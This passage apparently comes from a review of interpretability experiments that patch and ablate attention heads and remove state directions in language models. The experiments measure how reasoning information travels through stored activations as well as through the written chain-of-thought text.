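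No single head changed the output much. Dura and colleagues then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, selected the three best heads for each group, and patched them all together. The average divergence from the run with reasoning fell from 0.39 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Patching in activity from another problem's reasoning helped less, and random activity did not reproduce the improvement. These heads therefore transfer some information that is specific to the problem and some that seems more general.

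The patched run contains no written reasoning, so the effect cannot come from the answer position attending to it. But a head's output at a number in the middle of a sentence may not suit the answer position. Dura and colleagues also measured only the first token of the answer.

Zeroing the selected heads while the model wrote its reasoning reduced the number of correct answers from 21 of 32 to none. Zeroing the same number of random heads left 12 correct. In a stricter control, zeroing heads chosen for their response to random activity left four correct, so part of the damage may come from picking heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The ablation also ran at every token, so one early mistake could spoil all the text after it. In some failures, the model lost the phrase that introduces the answer or copied material from the example, which had little to do with reasoning. Dura and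 colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning and other functions.

### The words and the stored states

Each token the model writes affects later ones in two ways. It becomes part of the text, and later positions can attend to the states computed at its position. Those states also reflect the preceding text, so they can hold much more information than the token itself.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how a model's answer to one question changes its answer to a different question on the same topic. In a conversation about chess, for example, Armstrong fixed the model's answer to "Is chess a sport?" as either "Yes" or "No", so the two versions of the conversation differed in exactly one token. In 22 models, Armstrong then removed a single direction from the states across a band of layers, leaving the words unchanged. At most 17% of the first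 answer's influence remained, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models.

The result of a patch also depends on its layer. Armstrong restored the state of a "Yes" at the position of a "No". This reproduced the whole effect at the embedding but less of it in higher layers, because attention in lower layers had already copied information from the "No" state to later positions. A patch in a late layer may therefore fail because the information has already been copied elsewhere.

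These experiments used one-word answers. In a chain of thought, a patch can also change the next word the model writes, and that word carries the effect forward even if no later step uses the patched state again. Forcing the model to keep its original text measures the effect through the states alone, while letting it write freely measures the combined effect through the states and the text. One route can also make up for a change to the other. If the model can take the number of pens either from the written 12 or from a stored state that still holds 12, changing only one of them will leave the answer at 17.
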